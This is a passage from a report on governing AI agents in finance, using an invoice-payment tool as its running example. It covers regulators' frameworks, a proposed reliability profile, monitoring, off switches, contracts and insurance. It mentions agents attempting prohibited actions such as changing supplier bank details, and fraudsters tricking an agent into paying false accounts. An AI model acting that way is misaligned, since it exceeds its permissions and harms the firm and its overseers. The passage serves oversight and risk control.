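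Critics accept much of this. The earlier American Banker piece agrees that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing sensible projects, but objects that regulators removed the framework without replacing it. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, points out that fair-lending law, rules on refusals of credit and state laws all still apply, so a bank has lost only the single framework under which it could defend a model. Part of the industry had wanted to keep that framework. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) opposed a complete overhaul and asked regulators to clarify how the existing principles on models and suppliers applied to AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have since urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

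The critics had the better argument in April, because a small bank with no specialists gains little from being free to invent its own method. The OCC's framework weakens their case, at least for national banks. But neither document gives an error rate or a test that would settle whether a particular agent is good enough.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's guidance has no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs poorly. SS1/23 allows a model's output to be qualitative, so a language model that summarises loan agreements can count as a model. The statement applies to banks with permission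 to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. That rating would determine how strong the controls need to be.

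In July 2026, MAS and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk limits before an action goes ahead, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. If the invoice tool requested a $12,000 payment to a supplier, the software could confirm that the request came from the registered tool, that the tool may prepare payments of that size and that the supplier is on the approved list. It would hold or block the payment if any check failed. These checks stop forbidden actions however often the model attempts them, but they would still allow a payment for the wrong amount if it was within the limits.

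A bank that works in the UK, Singapore and the US might therefore have to validate the same language model in London and rate its importance in Singapore, while US model guidance does not cover it. Documenting the tool once, to the strictest of these standards, would probably be cheaper than documenting it separately for each country.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

None of these regimes prescribes a standard way to describe one deployed agent. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues proposed one in a working draft in September 2026, with support from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Their Agent Reliability Profile replaces the question "Is this agent reliable?" with a narrower claim that a test can disprove. The claim specifies the agent, its level of autonomy, its domain, the kinds of action covered and the controls in place.

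Hsu and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue. This report adds the invoice examples.

| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | A person is already doing the work | Suggests an amount that a clerk types in |
| T1 | Single actions, each at a person's request | The person | Fills in one payment form when a clerk asks |
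| T2 | Several steps, with a person approving every action that matters | The person | Prepares payments for a clerk to approve |
| T3 | The whole task, asking for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover | Pays familiar suppliers and passes on doubtful invoices |
| T4 | The whole task without approval; software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Pays within its limits and holds everything if a check fails |

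An agent gets the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its limits or fallback. The level depends on evidence as well as settings. If the logs show that the clerk approves everything by reflex, the tool counts as T3, even though its software requires approval. Hsu and colleagues also argue that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

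The domain description covers the use, data, customers and jurisdiction, and the consequences of a failure. The draft lists 52 possible uses in finance, from mortgage applications to margin calls. An agent should also recognise when a request falls outside its domain and then stop or ask for help. The firm has to test this as a separate ability.

Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo.

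| Class | Action | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read; analyse | Nothing to undo |
| A3, A4 | Draft for a person; recommend | Yes |
| A5 | Write internal notes or records | Yes |
| A6 | Commit an internal change, such as closing a case | Partly |
| A7 | Contact a customer or other outsider | Hardly |
| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | No |
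| A10 | Make a regulatory filing | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change permissions or infrastructure | No, and it can increase other risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or delegate to them | Multiplies what the agent can do |

A profile lists both permitted and prohibited classes of action. Judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads records is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Hsu and colleagues add that sensitive data can make even a read-only agent risky. Several agents may also be able to do together what none can do alone, for example if one finds an account, another prepares a transfer and a third submits it.

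The last part of the claim is the set of controls. The draft's catalogue has 55, including limited credentials, spending caps, approval steps, logs and a tested off switch. The draft does not require any particular set, but a claim fails if a control the firm has documented isn't working in the live system.

#### Minimum results and evidence

A profile also sets minimum results, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for missing one. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, a single invented fact in a draft report could keep the agent from meeting the profile, even if its average report is excellent. Hsu and colleagues' draft does not specify how many ordinary errors are acceptable, so the firm still needs the cost calculation to set its error tolerance.

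Three levels of evidence can support a profile:

- **Asserted (level 1):** the firm compiles the claim from its documents and settings without running the agent.
- **Validated (level 2):** the firm tests the agent in its own systems.
- **Verified (level 3):** a qualified independent assessor runs and signs the same tests.

Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of these. If an auditor has verified the agent's permissions but nobody has tested its controls, the profile remains at level 1. An agent can also receive a separate mark for running in a shared test environment, which makes its results comparable with other firms' results but adds no assurance about how it behaves in its own firm.

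Each entry shows whether someone measured it, read it from the system's settings, took it from a document or vouched for it. This can expose contradictions, such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when the agent's login can also change records. A level 1 profile records that conflict, and a level 2 test shows what the agent can actually do.

A profile expires on a set date, or earlier if something important changes. A new domain, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control or a change of model would normally void it. In the draft's two worked examples, profiles last only a month. Agents built on a shared company platform can inherit the platform's controls, which saves work, but they all lose their profiles if the platform's own profile becomes void.

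### A short profile for the invoice tool

Suppose the firm tests its tool with a person checking every payment. The tool gets 15 of 760 randomly chosen invoices wrong, or about 2%.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Autonomy | T2: a clerk approves every payment |
| Domain | Invoices in English and US dollars from approved suppliers, up to $20,000 each |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and supplier records (A1); compare and calculate (A2); enter draft payments (A5) |
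| Prohibited actions | Change supplier records (A6); contact suppliers (A7); release payments (A9); change permissions (A11); create agents (A12) |
| Controls | Login without payment rights; payment software that blocks unapproved accounts and amounts over $20,000; a full log; an image of the invoice beside each amount |
| Minimum results | Error rate below 7.375% with 95% confidence; no wrong account among the 200 added rare cases; no attempt at a prohibited action; checker finds at least 38 of 50 planted errors |
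| Results | Error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence; no wrong accounts; no prohibited attempts; 40 of 50 planted errors found |
| Evidence | Level 2 for autonomy, domain and actions; level 1 for controls; level 1 overall |
| Not covered | Other languages and currencies, new subsidiaries, payments without a checker |
| Valid for | Three months, or until the model, instructions, permissions or checking arrangements change |

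The minimum is 38 planted errors because matching the clerks requires a 75% catch rate. The overall level is only 1 because nobody has tried to get a forbidden payment past the payment software. The firm could raise the level to 2 by planting forbidden payments to test whether the software blocks them.

The profile would not support removing the checker, because doing so would change both the autonomy level and the permitted actions. The tool's error rate is also too high for unchecked work.

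### What nobody has tested about the proposal

The draft by Hsu and colleagues has two illustrative profiles, for a coding agent and a financial-crime agent, but no results from real deployments. They call the next step "empirical". Nobody has shown that two reviewers would put the same agent at the same level or in the same action classes. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a firm that holds each transfer overnight might argue that the transfer belongs in A8, as a transaction the firm can cancel, instead of A9.

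It is also not known whether agents with good profiles cause fewer incidents, which would make the profiles most useful. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question. They also have not settled what would qualify an independent assessor, or which patterns in approval logs would show careful review. Firms have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, particularly at the first two levels, where they assess themselves.

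The cost could be a problem too. A bank with 125 live uses of AI, the number BNY reports, would have to renew 1,500 profiles a year if each lasted a month. Much of this could be automated, but an automatic renewal that nobody reads would add little assurance. Hsu and colleagues accept that the idea should be dropped if profiles are expensive and don't help anyone make decisions.

Still, a firm can use the format without waiting for a standard. In an afternoon, it can write down the prohibited actions and the changes that end the approval, which an accuracy figure alone leaves out.

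### What NIST and ISO standards leave unmeasured

Suppliers often cite a recognised standard as evidence that their product is trustworthy. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Hsu and colleagues point out that it contains no threshold or benchmark, so a supplier can follow it and still have an unreliable agent.

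Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An accredited auditor examines whether an organisation has a sound system for managing AI, including responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for improvement. The certificate covers that management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent. A company could hold it even if its invoice tool got 10% of invoices wrong, provided the company had assessed that risk and was following its procedures for dealing with it.

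A certificate is still useful to a buyer because a certified supplier is more likely to keep incident records and control its changes, and the buyer depends on both. But the buyer should ask for the error rate separately.

### Monitoring live output

The checker's corrections already provide a rough way to monitor the invoice tool. The expected number is 160 a month, and chance would rarely cause a difference of more than 25 either way, so a larger difference is a reason to investigate.

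A firm that stops checking a tool's output still needs to test a random sample of it. Suppose the tool's error rate is 0.3% and ending the checks saves $10,400 a month. Each month, clerks reprocess 500 random invoices without seeing the tool's answers, which costs $3,000. The firm raises an alarm if the tool made five or more errors in that sample.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 500 invoices | Chance of an alarm that month |
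|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 0.625% | 3.1 | 21% |
| 1% | 5 | 56% |
| 2% | 10 | 97% |

The sample would catch a sudden failure but could miss a slow decline for months, so the firm should also add up the results over a longer period. A lower threshold would detect declines sooner but cause more false alarms.

If the error rate jumped to 2% on the first of the month, the tool would make about 170 extra errors by the end of it, costing $68,000. If clerks instead processed 25 of the sampled invoices each working day, the fifth error would turn up after about ten working days on average, which would halve the loss.

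Some signals cover every invoice and need no marking, such as the share that don't match their purchase orders or the share with low confidence. In the earlier confidence-score example, 30% of invoices had confidence below 99%. A rise to 40% would justify a larger sample that week, though it would not prove that the tool was making more errors.

Rare, serious errors need a separate alert. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework suggests monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. The invoice firm might stop the tool after a single attempt to change a supplier's bank details, regardless of its average performance.

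### Retesting after a change

Many suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model for a while, which gives the firm time to test the next one. Rerunning all 960 invoices from the original test costs only $96, because the right answers are already on file and a program can compare the new version's answers with them.

The firm should compare the individual errors as well as the total. Suppose the old and new versions each get 15 of the 760 random invoices wrong, but only five of those invoices are the same. The error rate hasn't changed, yet the firm now has ten unfamiliar errors that its controls may not catch. For example, the tool might now choose the wrong expense account instead of misreading amounts, and checking invoices against purchase orders would catch only the misread amounts.

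To detect changes the supplier hasn't announced, the firm can run the same 50 invoices every day for $5. It first needs to know how much the answers normally vary, or it will mistake ordinary randomness for a new version.

Hsu and colleagues describe how this could work for an agent that investigates problem payments. The release of a new model by the vendor is on the list of events that void the agent's profile. When it happens, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee in charge sees the new status the same day. A firm that can't stop using a tool for every update needs to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

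### Incident records and a way to stop

An incident record should include what the tool received, what it did, which version and settings were in use, who or what detected the problem, and what the firm lost and recovered. The firm should also record errors that a control stopped in time, because they show which control the firm depends on.

These records let the firm correct its original estimates. If the first 50 wrong payments cost an average of $650 each instead of the estimated $400, the error rate above which a check is worth its cost falls from 0.625% to about 0.38%. A tool with a 0.5% error rate, which was good enough to run without a checker under the old estimate, would need one again.

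A person who is always available should be able to stop the tool with one action that cancels both its current task and its access. The firm then needs to find everything the tool has done since the problem began. It can reverse most of this if it logs each change, copies its records every night and holds payments overnight. The OCC framework suggests that banks document and test such arrangements for their more consequential agents. A test can be as simple as stopping the tool one morning and timing how long it takes to restore the accounts.

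If the firm has kept only the 500 hours of clerks' time it needs for checking, its staff can process about 3,300 invoices a month by hand while the tool is off, and the other 6,700 will have to wait. The firm should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first, or it may restart the tool before repairing it because payments are late.

### What vendors promise

AI suppliers commonly promise in their contracts that the service will be available, but much less often that its answers will be right. Model developers generally provide output "as is" under their standard terms and leave the customer to check it. A supplier of a specialised tool may promise more, but its marketing figures give the customer little protection unless the contract includes them and defines an error.

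Suppliers usually limit their liability as well, and the American Banker piece puts the typical cap at 12 months of fees. The invoice firm pays $12,000 a year for its tool, so at $400 an error, the cap would cover 30 wrong payments. The sudden failure described above would cost the firm $68,000. It would recover at most 18% of that, and only if it could show that the supplier had broken the contract. A refund of that month's fees would be $1,000.

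Rights that help the firm avoid losses are therefore worth more than a refund. It can ask for:

- notice before a model changes, with access to the old version until the retest is complete
- logs in a form that its auditor can read
- prompt reports of faults that affected other customers
- a right to leave without penalty if the error rate on an agreed random sample goes above a stated limit

A small customer may not get these terms from a large model developer but may get some from the company that sells the finished tool. If it gets none, it can put stronger controls around the tool or choose a less risky use.

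Regulated firms also can't pass responsibility to the supplier. According to Orrick, SR 26-2's principles still apply even when a bank can't validate a supplier's model or obtain the information it wants. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a joint proposal for new guidance on suppliers in September, and in November its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond.

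### What insurers cover

Since January 1, 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which writes model wording for the industry, drafted the clauses. They are optional, so two firms with similar policies may have different cover. The American Banker piece cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though few people used the technology in 2021.

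The exclusion matters less to the invoice firm than it may seem, because general liability insurance would not normally repay money sent to the wrong supplier anyway. It mainly covers injury, property damage and certain harms to other people's reputation or rights. Other policies are more likely to cover a mistaken payment, though their wording varies.

| Loss | Policy to check | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
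| The tool pays the wrong supplier by mistake | Few standard policies cover this | An honest mistake is usually an ordinary business loss |
| A fraudster tricks the tool into paying a false account | Crime | The wording may require that the fraudster deceived an employee |
| A chatbot gives a customer wrong financial advice | Professional liability | The policy may have its own AI exclusion |
| An attacker uses an agent to steal customer data | Cyber | The insurer may refuse if the agent had broader access than the firm declared |

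A firm should describe its tools accurately when it renews these policies and ask for a written answer about a specific event, such as an agent releasing a payment that nobody approved.

There is a small market for insurance on AI performance. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's cover could apply if, for instance, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and a customer sued. To claim, a firm would need a trustworthy measurement of the chatbot's original accuracy, which is another reason to keep the test report.

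Insurance makes little sense for routine errors. The invoice firm loses about $16,000 a month to the 40 wrong payments that get past its checker, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover them. Insurance makes more sense for rare losses that the firm couldn't absorb. If one error in 1,000 cost $200,000, the firm's 480 wrong payments a year would give it a 38% chance of at least one such loss. These losses would cost an average of $96,000 a year, and a premium would have to exceed that too. The firm's payment software removes most of this risk by refusing any payment over $20,000 from the tool, though the firm must then pay clerks to process the larger invoices.
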